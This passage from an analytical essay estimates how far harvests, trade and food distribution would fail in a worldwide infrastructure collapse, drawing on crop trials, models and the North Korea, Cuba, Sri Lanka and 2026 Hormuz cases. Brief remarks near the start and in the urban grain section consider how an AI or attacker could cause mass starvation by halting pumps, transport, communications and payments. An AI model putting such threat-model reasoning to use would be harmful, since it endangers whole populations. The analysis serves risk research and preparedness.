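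The share who died was highest where armed people had the most control over the victims. In Cambodia, for example, the Khmer Rouge marched people out of the towns and made them work under guard, and 1.21 million starved, about 15% of the population. The cases also differed in length, weather and the amount of food nearby, so control does not explain all of the variation in death rates.

Deliberately starving people who can move, farm or trade has therefore required armed enforcement on the ground. An AI could stop pumps and lorries remotely, but it would need human recruits or many robots to search farmhouses for hidden grain or turn people back on country roads. This is a more specific version of Vermeer's point that an AI would need control over physical systems.

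Famines have also killed on this scale without a siege. Ireland lost about an eighth of its people in the 1840s, when a disease destroyed the potato crop and the British government gave too little help. In Bengal in 1943, about 2.1 million people died, or 3% of the population, many of them because they could not afford food at wartime prices. Enforcement matters most when there is food within reach, and is unnecessary when there is none or people have nothing to trade for it.

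People who left Leningrad went to parts of the Soviet Union that could feed them at least a little, and Kyiv's residents walked to villages with food to spare. In a worldwide collapse, refugees could find the next region just as hungry. Tikopia is a small-scale example of people having nowhere to go. Cyclones had ruined the island's crops, and the sea cut people off as effectively as an army would have, but five-sixths of them survived, with some help from relief ships.

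Distance could also keep some people in a large city from reaching food, as a siege would. One person needs about 250 kilograms of grain a year, so at 3 tonnes per hectare a city of ten million needs the harvest from about 8,300 square kilometres. If a quarter of the surrounding land grows grain, the fields that feed the city extend about 100 kilometres from its centre. For a city the size of occupied Kyiv, the distance is about 20 kilometres, which a healthy person can walk in a day. Many people in a modern megacity would be too weak to walk 100 kilometres by the time they realised that no lorries were coming. Villagers might also refuse to sell, or block the roads themselves.

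The argument that people would have nowhere to go is strong for large cities, where most people would depend on moving or trading. It is much weaker for people who already grow their own food, because they don't need a refuge or a market. Ukraine's farmers starved because armed brigades took the grain from their homes. Commercial farmers are less secure than people who grow their own food, because what they could eat or share after the first harvest would depend on how much their land yields without fertilizer and diesel.

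## Farm trials and crop models without industrial inputs

In a lasting collapse, harvests would shrink even if every farmer kept working, because factories would stop making fertilizer and pumps would stop delivering water. Field trials measure the loss well but only on a few plots, while crop models cover the whole world using much rougher data.

### How synthetic nitrogen feeds people

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but in a form most plants can't use. Beans, clover and other legumes can use it because bacteria in their roots convert it. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented an industrial way to do this, and Carl Bosch developed it for large factories. Hydrogen, usually from natural gas, reacts with nitrogen from the air over an iron catalyst at high temperature and pressure to form ammonia. About 80% of the ammonia goes into fertilizer. The factories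 need a constant supply of gas and electricity, so production would stop almost as soon as either ran out.

*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and food, had put the share at about 40% for the end of the 20th century.

A short calculation comes close to the 2008 figure. Erisman et al. estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. They assume that, without the extra nitrogen, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. That gives about 2.3 people per hectare (1.9 × 1.2). The other 2.0 people, or 47% of the 4.3, depend on synthetic nitrogen. The 20% is a judgement, and if better crops and machines alone would have added 50%, the share drops to 34%.

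The estimate is also based on people's actual diets and waste. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, while people ate only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in their food. Much of the rest washed into rivers, escaped into the air or went into animal feed. If people ate the feed grain themselves and wasted less, fewer of them would depend on synthetic nitrogen, so "nearly half of humanity" is not a forecast of how many would die without it.

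### Wheat without fertilizer

The longest-running trial is at Broadbalk, a field at the Rothamsted research station north of London. Researchers have grown wheat there every year since 1843 on long strips that get different fertilizers. *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, by Poulton, Johnston and colleagues, reports the yields. The table shows yields of one modern variety between 2013 and 2018, on strips that differed mainly in how much nitrogen they got.

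| Nitrogen applied (kg per hectare) | Wheat yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 48 | 3.1 |
| 96 | 4.9 |
| 144 | 6.0 |
| 192 | 7.2 |
| 288 | 8.4 |

Wheat grown without nitrogen fertilizer yields 88% less than wheat given the highest rate. If fertilizer is scarce, spreading it evenly produces more wheat, because the first 48 kilograms per hectare raise yields far more than the last 48. A farmer with six hectares and 288 kilograms of nitrogen would harvest about 13.5 tonnes in total by putting it all on one hectare, but nearly 19 tonnes by spreading it evenly.

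Rothamsted Research's *Broadbalk mean long-term winter wheat grain yields* puts the yield of the completely unfertilized strip at around 1 tonne per hectare since 1852. This shows the level yields eventually reach, but not how fast they fall. A maize trial by the seed and pesticide company Bayer, described in *Long-Term Impact of Fertilizer Withdrawal on Corn Yield Potential and Soil Properties*, is a better guide to the speed. In 2010, after a soya crop, unfertilized maize still yielded 185 bushels per acre (11.6 tonnes per hectare). The yield fell to 113 bushels in 2011 and settled a few years later at around 70, 62% below the 2010 yield.

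The delay comes from nitrogen left in the soil by earlier fertilizer and crops. Soils that start out fertile can support crops for much longer. Maharjan et al. (2021) describe a Nebraska field where maize was grown without fertilizer for 30 years from 1912, and yields declined over that time as the former prairie soil lost fertility. In a wheat trial that began in 1911, yields on unfertilized plots rose over eight decades, probably because of better varieties and weed control, according to Top Crop Manager. Farmers in a collapse could not count on those improvements. On heavily fertilized land, the most likely pattern is one fairly good harvest followed by a steep fall.

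Losing herbicides and labour would also reduce yields. At Broadbalk, large groups of men once hoed the weeds by hand. Many did not return from the First World War, others left for better wages in the towns, and by the 1920s weeds had cut yields markedly on every strip. When researchers abandoned one end of the field in 1882, the wheat there survived for only four years, according to Rothamsted Research's *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment* (2024).

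Broadbalk is a single field, and its founders did not randomize or repeat the treatments as a modern trial would. It also has tractors, fresh seed and skilled staff, so it can't show what happens when those disappear along with the fertilizer.

### Diesel and pumped water

Most farm machinery runs on diesel. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that the world's farms use the equivalent of 111 million tonnes of oil a year, and that above-ground tanks would hold 147 million tonnes of diesel after a collapse. They conclude that tractors could keep working for about a year. This is optimistic, because hospitals, waterworks and lorries would need the same diesel, and the German parliament's study found that even plentiful stocks are hard to deliver when telephones don't work.

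After that, farmers would need animals. Moersdorf and colleagues allow one draught animal for every five hectares, or about 300 million for the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. The world has enough cattle, more than 1.4 billion, but few of them have ever pulled a plough, and few farms in rich countries own a plough that an ox could pull.

Pumped water has no comparable reserve. Irrigated fields make up about 20% of cultivated land and produce about 40% of the world's food. Canals supply some of them by gravity, but in South Asia much of the water comes from underground. India has more than 20 million irrigation wells, most with electric or diesel pumps. Without pumps, the summer monsoon would still water much of the rice, but wheat grows in the dry winter and depends on irrigation in and around Punjab.

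Muscle power could replace the pumps only where the water is shallow. A hectare of wheat that needs 300 millimetres of irrigation needs 3,000 tonnes of water. Lifting that water 10 metres takes about 80 kilowatt-hours, which costs very little with an electric pump. A person can do about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of steady work a day, so irrigating one hectare would take one person more than four months of daily pumping. From 30 metres down, it would take over a year, too long to save the crop. Oxen are several times stronger, and Indian farmers used them at wells before electricity, but they would also be needed for ploughing.

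### A model of the world's harvests

Moersdorf and colleagues made the first detailed map of how crop yields might fall across the world after global catastrophic infrastructure loss, their term for a worldwide failure of electricity and the industry that runs on it. They list coordinated cyberattacks among its possible causes. Several of them belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches and promotes emergency foods.

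They studied wheat, rice, maize and soya beans, which together supply 57% of the calories in human diets. They divided the world into a grid of cells about 9 kilometres across at the equator. For each cell they collected the yield of each crop, the nitrogen and pesticide use, the share of land under irrigation, whether farmers used machinery, and the climate and soil. They then fitted an equation of this form to 80% of the cells and checked it on the rest:

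ln(yield) = a + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

The equation gives the logarithm of the yield, so each input changes the yield by a percentage. The last step was to replace today's inputs with the amounts farmers might have in a collapse and calculate the new yield.

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled two phases. In the first year, powered irrigation stops at once, and farmers have roughly a tenth of their usual fertilizer and pesticide but enough diesel. From the second year, the fertilizer, pesticide and diesel are gone. In both phases, people have slaughtered most livestock, and the only manure comes from draught cattle.

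| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |

Soya does well at first because it gets nitrogen from the air, but its yield drops sharply once the machines stop. Losses are largest where farming is most industrial. They rise from about 30% in the first year to 48% later in North America, and from about 25% to 44% in Europe. Parts of Central Europe lose up to 75%. Africa loses about 26% on average, with little difference between the phases, and many areas lose much less because their farmers already buy few inputs.

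#### How far to trust it

The model compares different places rather than following one farm as it loses its fertilizer. A district that uses little nitrogen today has crop varieties, tools and skills suited to low inputs, which a farmer in Iowa who suddenly ran out would lack.

The most important omissions are seed supply, crop varieties and farmers' ability to change their methods. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from a hybrid crop usually yields less. Modern varieties are also bred to grow with plenty of fertilizer, and there may not be enough seed of older ones to plant all the land. Moersdorf and colleagues left these factors out because no global data exist, and they expect that including them would increase the losses. An earlier estimate was a 60% fall, assuming that yields would return to pre-industrial levels.

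The figures for Africa are particularly uncertain. Data on pesticides and machinery there are sparse, and where yields are already very low, the equation overestimates them, so it could miss losses. In some grid cells it predicts that yields would rise in a collapse, and the researchers reset those changes to zero. It also implausibly predicts that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides.

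In the model, going from the highest to the lowest nitrogen use cuts wheat yields by 45%, about half the fall from nitrogen alone at Broadbalk. Part of the difference arises because Broadbalk's poorest strips have gone without nitrogen for well over a century, but manure would make up little of it. One animal for every five hectares supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, while Broadbalk's manure strip gets about 250 kilograms and yields 5.6 tonnes per hectare.

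Accounting for other omissions would make the estimated losses smaller. Farmers could plant more beans and clover, return human waste to the fields, or grow food on land now used for cotton and tobacco. Nitrogen already in the soil would also reduce losses in the first year or two. For later years, losses of 35–60% are a reasonable range for the world as a whole, which can be partly checked against what happened in countries that suddenly lost fuel or fertilizer.

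### What happens to trade

Countries that import their grain would lose food even if their own fields did well. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025), which two of Moersdorf's co-authors helped write, applied the later-year losses to the 2022 network of trade in grain and soya. If a country's yield falls by 30%, the model cuts all its exports by 30%. In the model, most countries lose 25–50% of their imports, and some in Africa and Europe lose up to 60% of their wheat imports.

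This is close to a best case, and Jehn and colleagues call it the minimum change to expect. An exporter that grows 100 tonnes, eats 70 and sells 30 has nothing to spare after a 30% loss, yet in the model it still sells 21. Many governments would probably ban exports well before losses got that high. The model also leaves out the loss of transport, although ships need fuel and ports need power. In a worldwide collapse, an importing country would be safer planning to receive almost nothing.

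### Enough calories on paper

Animals eat 36% of the world's crop calories, and another 9% goes to biofuel and other uses, according to García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*. If people ate all the crops themselves, they would have about 70% more calories. So people now get about 59 of every 100 calories grown, including those that come back as meat, milk and eggs.

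The table uses this to estimate how much would be left for people if nothing went to feed or fuel. It assumes all crops lose the same share.

| Case | Harvest (today = 100) | Food for people compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| First year, smallest loss (15%) | 85 | 144% |
| First year, largest loss (37%) | 63 | 107% |
| Later years, smallest loss (35%) | 65 | 110% |
| Later years, largest loss (48%) | 52 | 88% |
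| Pre-industrial yields (60%) | 40 | 68% |

The world's food supply averages a little under 3,000 calories per person per day, including what people throw away. Even 68% of that is about 2,000, close to the 2,100 that researchers use as a basic ration. That much food might just support the present population if everyone shared equally and wasted nothing.

Less food would be left to eat than the table suggests. Farmers have to keep back roughly 0.15 to 0.2 tonnes of wheat per hectare as seed, which is about 2% of an 8-tonne harvest but nearly a fifth of a 1-tonne harvest. Rats, damp and insects would also destroy more of the grain once dryers and sealed stores stopped working.

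Stored grain could cover part of the gap. World reserves would last about four to seven months, depending on the estimate and the time of year, but they are spread very unevenly between countries. Richards (2025) calculates in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* that American crop stocks could feed the country for 21–22 months from their low point in September, and for almost 70 months from December, just after the main harvest. This assumes strict rationing, much less waste, and no grain for animals or biofuel. People would eat mostly maize and soya, and many households would have to learn to grind and cook them without a working kitchen.

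### Getting grain into a city

These harvests would do little for a city that the grain didn't reach. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* points out that famines often happen because people can't get food that exists. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport still works.

A city of ten million needs about 6,850 tonnes of grain a day. If yields fell by 48%, the fields that feed it would have to extend about 140 kilometres from the centre instead of 100, not counting the land needed to feed the farmers and villagers. The average load would then travel over 90 kilometres. An ox cart that carries a tonne and covers 25 kilometres a day would take more than a week to make the round trip. The city would therefore need about 50,000 carts on the road at any time.

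The same job looks easy with lorries. About 275 lorry loads a day, each of 25 tonnes, would be enough and would use less than a litre of diesel per resident per year. Reserving a small part of the fuel stocks for moving grain could therefore keep many cities fed for as long as the diesel stayed usable. Some lorries could also run on gas from heated wood, as many did in Europe during the Second World War.

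Organising the deliveries is harder. Somebody has to find the grain, persuade farmers to part with it, get fuel to the drivers and tell them where to go within the few days or weeks before people in the city start to starve or leave. Farmers would have little reason to accept money if there was nothing to buy with it. An attacker that kept communications and payments down could do a great deal of harm without attacking the lorries. Many large cities also have no such farmland around them. The Gulf cities, for example, depend on grain that arrives by sea.

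### Emergency foods

Researchers have proposed many ways of making food when harvests fail. Most are meant for a sky darkened by nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, with factories still running. In an infrastructure collapse, there would be normal sunlight but no working factories, so some of the most productive methods would be useless.

Richards favours edible bacteria grown on natural gas. He estimates that factories costing around $530 billion could feed the whole United States this way, using about 16% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity. The country could also convert paper mills, breweries and ethanol plants to turn wood into sugar, which might supply about half its calories for a year. He assumes that the disaster destroys all farming but leaves industry intact. A country without power could make neither food, though a region spared by the collapse could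 make them for its neighbours. Plastic greenhouses and large-scale land clearing also depend on factories or heavy machines.

Cattle, sheep and goats need far fewer industrial inputs, since they can turn grass and straw into milk and meat. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that grass-fed milk could meet about 8.5% of the world's calorie needs. It is unclear whether modern dairy cows, which normally eat a lot of grain, would thrive on straw.

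Households can also extract protein from leaves with simple tools by crushing the leaves, heating the juice until the protein clots, and drying the clots. The product is bitter and takes a lot of work to make, and some leaves are poisonous. One analysis found that leaf protein from crop residues might meet the calorie needs of 4 to 18 million people in Nigeria, but no real programme would probably reach the upper figure.

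Seaweed is the largest of the low-technology options. It grows on ropes with buoys and anchors, and in one model, farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie needs in under a year. But that model was for a nuclear winter, and it relied on factories to make enormous amounts of rope. People also can't eat much seaweed before the iodine becomes harmful. Fish supply under 2% of the world's calories now, and a fleet without diesel would catch less.

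García Martínez and colleagues repeatedly call for trials of how fast people could expand production of these foods, because hardly anyone has tried it at scale. If a population lost power but still had sunlight, eating the grain now fed to animals would provide far more food, far sooner, wherever people could reach that grain.

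## Countries that suddenly lost fuel or fertilizer

In the early 1990s North Korea and Cuba lost the cheap oil, fertilizer and machinery that the Soviet Union had sent them for decades. North Korea then had a famine, but Cuba did not. Sri Lanka banned imported fertilizer in 2021, and in 2026 Cuba lost its oil while a war blocked much of the world's fertilizer trade. These cases show how governments and households react when the inputs stop, which farm trials don't measure.

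### North Korea's famine

North Korea had about 22 million people and only about 2 million hectares of arable land, so it farmed intensively, with heavy doses of fertilizer and electric irrigation pumps. Around 1991 Moscow began to demand payment in hard currency at world prices. By 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia were about a tenth of their late-1980s level. China kept sending some oil, but total supplies had fallen by more than half by the mid-1990s. Fertilizer factories ran short of power and parts, leaving farmers with perhaps a fifth to a third of the fertilizer they had used in 1989. UN missions found roughly four-fifths of farm machinery idle.

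Nobody knows exactly how far harvests fell. By South Korean estimates, grain output fell about 20%, from 4.4 million tonnes in 1991 to 3.5 million in 1995. UN missions estimated about 2.7 million tonnes for 1997. North Korea's claim of 8 million tonnes in the 1980s, which would make the fall much steeper, was probably inflated. Floods in 1995 and 1996 and a drought in 1997 also reduced harvests, so lost inputs explain only part of the decline. The harvests of those years provided 120–160 kilograms of grain per person, but someone living mainly on grain needs about 250 a year.

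Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Excess deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean government | 1995–98 | 220,000 | 1% |
| Two censuses | 1993–2000 | 240,000 to 420,000 | 1–2% |
| Official death rates and child malnutrition | 1995–2000 | 600,000 to 1 million | 3–5% |
| Interviews with refugees | 1995–98 | about 3 million | 14% |

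The highest estimate comes from Good Friends, a South Korean Buddhist charity that interviewed refugees in China. Robinson, Lee and colleagues conducted a similar but more careful survey for *Mortality in North Korean migrant households* (1999), asking 440 migrants about deaths in their households. They found an average death rate of 42.8 per 1,000 a year from 1995 to 1997, compared with 5.5 in the 1993 census. If that rate had applied to the whole country, there would have been about 2.5 million excess deaths. But most of the migrants came from one north-eastern province that suffered unusually badly, and hungry families had the most reason to leave.

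*The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact* (Goodkind and West, 2001) estimated 600,000 to 1 million deaths, using the ages at which people died in China's 1958–62 famine as a guide. *Demographic Changes in North Korea* (Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, 2012) used a second census to reconstruct the population between 1993 and 2008. Its lower range is probably the best available, though it relies on data from a government that had reasons to hide deaths. Both estimates fall within 1–5% of the population.

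### Cuba's "Special Period"

Cuba's losses were of a similar size. Between 1989 and 1992, its oil imports fell from 13 million tonnes to 6.1 million, its fertilizer imports from 1.3 million tonnes to 0.3 million, and its animal feed imports by 70% (Rosset and Benjamin, *The Greening of the Revolution*, 1994). The sugar harvest, which paid for much of the country's food, dropped from about 7 million tonnes in 1992 to 4.2 million in 1993.

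The average Cuban's daily intake fell from 2,899 calories in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, below the basic ration of 2,100, according to *Impact of Energy Intake, Physical Activity, and Population-wide Weight Loss* (Franco, Orduñez and colleagues, 2007). People also walked and cycled far more because there was no petrol. In a later study, the same group put the average weight loss at about 5.5 kilograms. Deaths from diabetes and heart disease then fell for several years, because many Cubans had been overweight.

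The diet was also short of vitamins. From 1991 to 1993, about 50,000 people developed a nerve disease that blurred their vision or numbed their hands and feet. *Epidemic Optic Neuropathy in Cuba* (1995) linked the form that affects the eyes to smoking, especially cigars, and to a lack of B vitamins and other nutrients. Very few patients died, and new cases soon became rare after the government gave vitamin tablets to the whole population in 1993.

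Cuba still had some excess deaths. *The impact of the economic crisis and the US embargo on health in Cuba* (Garfield and Santana, 1997) found that the death rate among people aged 65 and over rose by about 15% between 1989 and 1993. Cuba had roughly a million people of that age, so the rise amounts to about 7,000 extra deaths a year, or 0.06% of the population. Infant mortality continued to fall.

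### Why only one of them starved

Both governments rationed food, so rationing itself can't explain the difference. Cuba's ration fell to perhaps half of what people needed, but shops kept distributing it to everyone. North Korea's distribution system stopped supplying much of the north-east in 1994, according to Andrew Natsios, a former US aid official, in *The Great North Korean Famine* (2001). In 1995 the government also cut the grain that farm families could keep from 167 to 107 kilograms per person a year. Farmers responded by harvesting early and hiding grain, which left even less for the towns.

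Land and climate explain much of the difference. Cuba had about three times as much arable land per person as North Korea, and some crops grow there in every month of the year. North Korea has one main growing season and freezing winters, when people without fuel burn more calories to keep warm. North Korea's yields also depended heavily on fertilizer, which made the shock harder to absorb.

Cuba's famous urban gardens probably did little to help it through the crisis. Most appeared after 1993, the hungriest year, and they mainly grew vegetables. Even 300 grams of vegetables a day, a target that some cities reached later in the decade, contains under 100 calories. The gardens must have helped provide vitamins, but Cuba got through the worst of the crisis on rationed rice, beans and sugar, much of it from abroad.

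In *Famine in North Korea*, Haggard and Noland (2007) put most of the blame on the state. They point out that the government cut its own food purchases as foreign aid arrived, in effect using the aid to save money. In 1999 it bought 40 fighter jets from Kazakhstan. Cuba, by contrast, made deep cuts to its armed forces and protected health spending. Haggard and Noland's argument is persuasive for the later 1990s, when North Korea had aid to divert, but less so for 1994, when the country had little foreign currency and was not yet receiving much food aid.

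Aid can't explain why Cuba escaped famine, because North Korea received far more of it. But North Korea's aid came late, and Natsios says little reached the north-east before the middle of 1997. The effect of freedom to move is harder to judge. North Koreans needed a permit to leave their home area, and police rounded up people who wandered in search of food, while residents of Havana could cycle into the countryside and barter with farmers. But the permit system was breaking down as the famine went on, and nobody has measured how many lives an earlier breakdown would have saved.

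No analysis can determine how much each cause contributed, because there are only two countries and they differ in at least five ways. But North Korea's food supply per person was already dangerously low when its distribution system failed, so unequal distribution became fatal. Many Cubans would also have died on an average of 1,863 calories a day if some provinces had received 2,500 and others 1,000.

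### Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban

Sri Lanka is a cleaner test of the effect of losing fertilizer, because its government cut off the supply by decree. In the spring of 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides, partly to make farming organic and partly to save foreign currency. Protests forced him to lift most of the ban in November, too late for much of the main rice crop. That season's harvest was about 1.9 million tonnes of unmilled rice, 37% less than the 3.1 million harvested a year earlier.

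In Moersdorf and colleagues' model, rice yields fall by 32% in the first year of a worldwide collapse, even with powered irrigation gone as well. Sri Lanka's loss was slightly larger, although its canals and most of its tractors were still working. This suggests that the model underestimates rice losses, but one season in one country can't disprove a global model, and Sri Lankan farmers had also lost their weedkillers with very little warning.

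Sri Lanka imported hundreds of thousands of tonnes of rice in 2022 and had no famine. Millions of people did cut back on food that year, but the fertilizer ban was only one of the causes. By then the country had also run out of foreign currency and could not pay for fuel or medicine.

### Cuba without oil in 2026

Cuba's second fuel crisis began in January 2026, when President Trump cut off the island's oil supply. The grid collapsed on 18 September for at least the sixth time since then, according to CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026). Morales (2026), in *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026*, counts it as the eighth total blackout of the year.

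Cuba is short of power even between grid collapses. On 8 June the peak shortfall was 2,045 megawatts, or 67% of demand, and some districts of Havana had electricity for only one or two hours a day, as Briotti (2026) reports in *Nella Cuba senza elettricità i bambini muoiono per mancanza di farmaci essenziali*. On 25 October the shortfall was still above 1,700 megawatts, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026).

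Most of Cuba's alarming health figures do not measure the effect of the oil cut-off. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in June that infant mortality had doubled to 9.9 deaths per 1,000 births, and he called for an end to US sanctions. *Cuba's Infant Deaths Jump to 9.9 per 1,000* (The Rio Times, 2026) gives that number as the Cuban health ministry's rate for 2025, up from 7.1. Oil was still arriving in 2025. *Cuban Health Crisis Reaches Critical Levels* (Colon, 2026) quotes a slightly lower rate of 9.3 from Deputy Prime Minister Eduardo Martínez Díaz, who compared it with rates of four or five in Cuba's best years.

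Türk also said that survival among children with cancer had fallen from 85% to 65%. Martínez Díaz confirmed the 20-point drop and said that more than 100,000 people were waiting for surgery. Doctors usually measure cancer survival over five years, so a fall that large would have to reflect several years of shortages. Diario de Cuba's *La ONU atribuye a las sanciones de EEUU el aumento* (2026) makes the same objection to the UN's account, noting that neither trend is new. Before January, fuel shortages, blackouts and older sanctions were already harming Cuban hospitals, and many doctors had emigrated.

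Cuba's food output has fallen by 60%, according to Türk, who blamed the lack of fuel. Briotti's account gives no starting year, and Cuban production of rice and pork had been shrinking since about 2018, so the 60% may include earlier losses. Cuba imports most of its food. If it grows a quarter of what it eats, a 60% fall in output removes about 15% of its food supply, provided imports continue.

These changes are serious, but they don't amount to mass death. Cuba has about 70,000 births a year, so the rise in infant mortality in 2025 means roughly 200 more infant deaths than at the previous year's rate. In November 2026 the head of the World Health Organization said in Havana that life expectancy had fallen for the first time since 1950 (Garcia, 2026, *Life Expectancy in Cuba Plummets for the First Time Since 1950*). None of these figures is a count of excess deaths since January, which would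 need good data on emigration, as it did in Puerto Rico.

Cuba also still receives some outside aid. Mexico sent six shipments between February and mid-June, but by then a UN relief plan of more than $90 million had received only a third of its funding.

### The Hormuz fertilizer disruption

The other shock of 2026 affected many countries at once. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) reports that the strait had carried about a third of the world's traded urea, the most common nitrogen fertilizer, and nearly half of all sulphur shipped by sea, which factories need to make phosphate fertilizer. Most countries make much of their own urea, so a third of the trade is only about a tenth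 of world production.

#### How much trade stopped

Fertilizer exports from the Gulf fell from nearly 600,000 tonnes a week in late February to 60,000 in early June, according to ship-tracking data in Insurance Journal's *Fertilizer Ships Face Long Backlog Even if Hormuz Reopens* (2026). Maritime Logistics Professional's *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported more shipments within days of an interim deal on 17 June, but *UN trade data shows Hormuz disruption cut fertilizer and chemical exports sharply* (Clarksen, 2026) describes flows at or near zero through late August. In September the Middle East's exports were 70–75% below normal, according to an analyst cited in EconoTimes' *Kpler Analyst Puts September Middle East Fertilizer Export Drop at 70%-75%* (2026). The September figure may look better than the near-zero flows partly because some of the region's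 exporters, such as Oman, have ports outside the strait.

Estimates of the effect on world fertilizer trade differ. Dawn's *Global fertiliser trade down 30pc this year amid Mideast war* (2026) reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) recorded 41 million tonnes in the first four months of the year, down from 58 million a year earlier. The war had lasted only two of those months, in which the Gulf would have shipped about 5 million tonnes at 600,000 tonnes a week. Export limits elsewhere, high prices or late customs data must explain the rest of the 17 million tonne fall. MarineLink's *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (2026) reports that the shipping association BIMCO found a smaller fall of 11% between the start of the war and mid-June. BIMCO's figure fits the blockade better, since the Gulf normally supplies 16% of all fertilizer shipments.

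China and the United States filled part of the gap by exporting more nitrogen in the first half of the year. By September nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, but phosphate stayed scarce and expensive because sulphur was in short supply, according to *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), an analysis by IFPRI, a food policy institute in Washington.

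#### What farmers did and what they harvested

Evidence about farmers is mostly second-hand. A person close to the UN's efforts told Reuters that some farmers in Latin America had skipped their second maize planting, according to DatamarNews' *Diplomatic push underway on Hormuz fertiliser proposal, UN says, as shortages bite*. Officials in Nepal said farmers there could no longer afford fertilizer. In India and Pakistan, which import the most fertilizer, subsidies protect farmers from world prices, according to the Food Security Portal. Many of those farmers therefore had less reason to cut back.

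No measured fall in the world's harvest can yet be traced to the blockade. In June the FAO forecast a 2026 cereal crop of 2.982 billion tonnes, only 2% below the previous year's record, with ample stocks, according to Syngenta's *Global Food Supplies Ample, but Risks Growing*. Any damage would show up months after farmers cut back on fertilizer. IFDC, a fertilizer research centre, expects the biggest effects in 2027, according to its *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #26* (2026). A strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall in many countries, will make it hard to tell how much of a poor harvest is due to missing fertilizer.

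#### The UN's shipping plan

The United Nations set up a task force in March to get fertilizer ships through the strait. Its plan would register the ships, give fertilizer and its raw materials priority, and monitor each passage so that neither side mistakes a cargo for a threat. The plan needs the consent of both Iran and the United States, which has its own blockade of Iranian ports.

The plan still lacked that consent on 14 November, when Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the task force, appealed to both governments again at the COP31 climate talks. Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that he said five fertilizer ships a day would be enough and that the system could start within seven to ten days. More than 40 loaded ships were stuck in June, and five ships a day would clear a backlog of that size in a little over a week.

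Moreira da Silva also warned that 45 million people could face severe hunger, but only if farmers in several regions keep missing their planting seasons. That figure is for people who would be acutely short of food, most of whom would survive. Prices have already risen. He said fertilizer costs 30% more than before the war, and Sudan's finance minister told him that food prices there had doubled in six months, though Sudan's own war must be a large part of the reason.

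### From one country's loss to a loss everywhere

Crops respond to a lack of nitrogen in the same way whether the shortage is national or global, so Sri Lanka's 37% is useful evidence about harvests in a worldwide collapse, at least for rice. The death tolls are a much weaker guide, because all of these countries could still get supplies from abroad. Sri Lanka bought rice, Cuba bought food and kept nearly half its oil in the 1990s, and North Korea eventually received large-scale aid. The Hormuz disruption stayed manageable because factories in China and the United States were still running.

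In a worldwide collapse there would be no such suppliers, and supplies of fuel and fertilizer would fall to zero instead of by half or three-quarters. A country with as little farmland per person as North Korea could lose a much larger share of its people than North Korea did. Countries with plenty of land and few people, such as Argentina, might lose far fewer to hunger.

The world has one reserve that North Korea lacked, the grain now fed to animals. North Koreans already ate most of the grain they grew. But most of the world's feed grain is in the Americas, Europe and China, and poor countries that import food could not count on anyone to ship it to them.

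## Violence and cooperation after breakdown

The number of people the remaining food could feed depends partly on whether they share it or fight over it. Sociologists who study disasters expect people who lose power and police protection mostly to help one another, while many other people expect violence within days. The sociologists' evidence is good for the first days of a local disaster, but much thinner for a starving population that expects no relief.

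### What disaster researchers found

In the early 1950s, the US military funded academic research on peacetime disasters to learn how civilians would behave after a nuclear or biological attack, according to the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*. The sociologists E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963. Its teams travelled to disaster areas, often within days, and interviewed residents, officials and rescue workers. *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) drew on more than 535 of the centre's field studies and on research from about three dozen countries.

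Quarantelli found that panic, in the sense of wild flight, is extremely rare. It usually requires a sudden threat to life in a confined space, an open exit, and nobody nearby who can help. These conditions can arise in a nightclub fire but not in a city slowly running out of food. Survivors typically carry out over 90% of rescues, and they turn to relatives and friends for food and shelter long before they turn to relief organisations.

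Looting is also rare. Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, reports that 70–90% of people in a stricken area typically hear stories of looting, even though often none seems to have occurred. When it does happen, it is usually furtive and local people condemn it, whereas in a riot residents loot openly with their neighbours' support. Crime as a whole usually falls during the emergency. Police who are busy with rescues may record fewer crimes, but Quarantelli notes that surveys of residents don't show a hidden rise either.

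He limits these findings to rich, urbanised countries, and mostly to disasters that hit one community while the surrounding area can still help. He regards larger catastrophes as different in kind.

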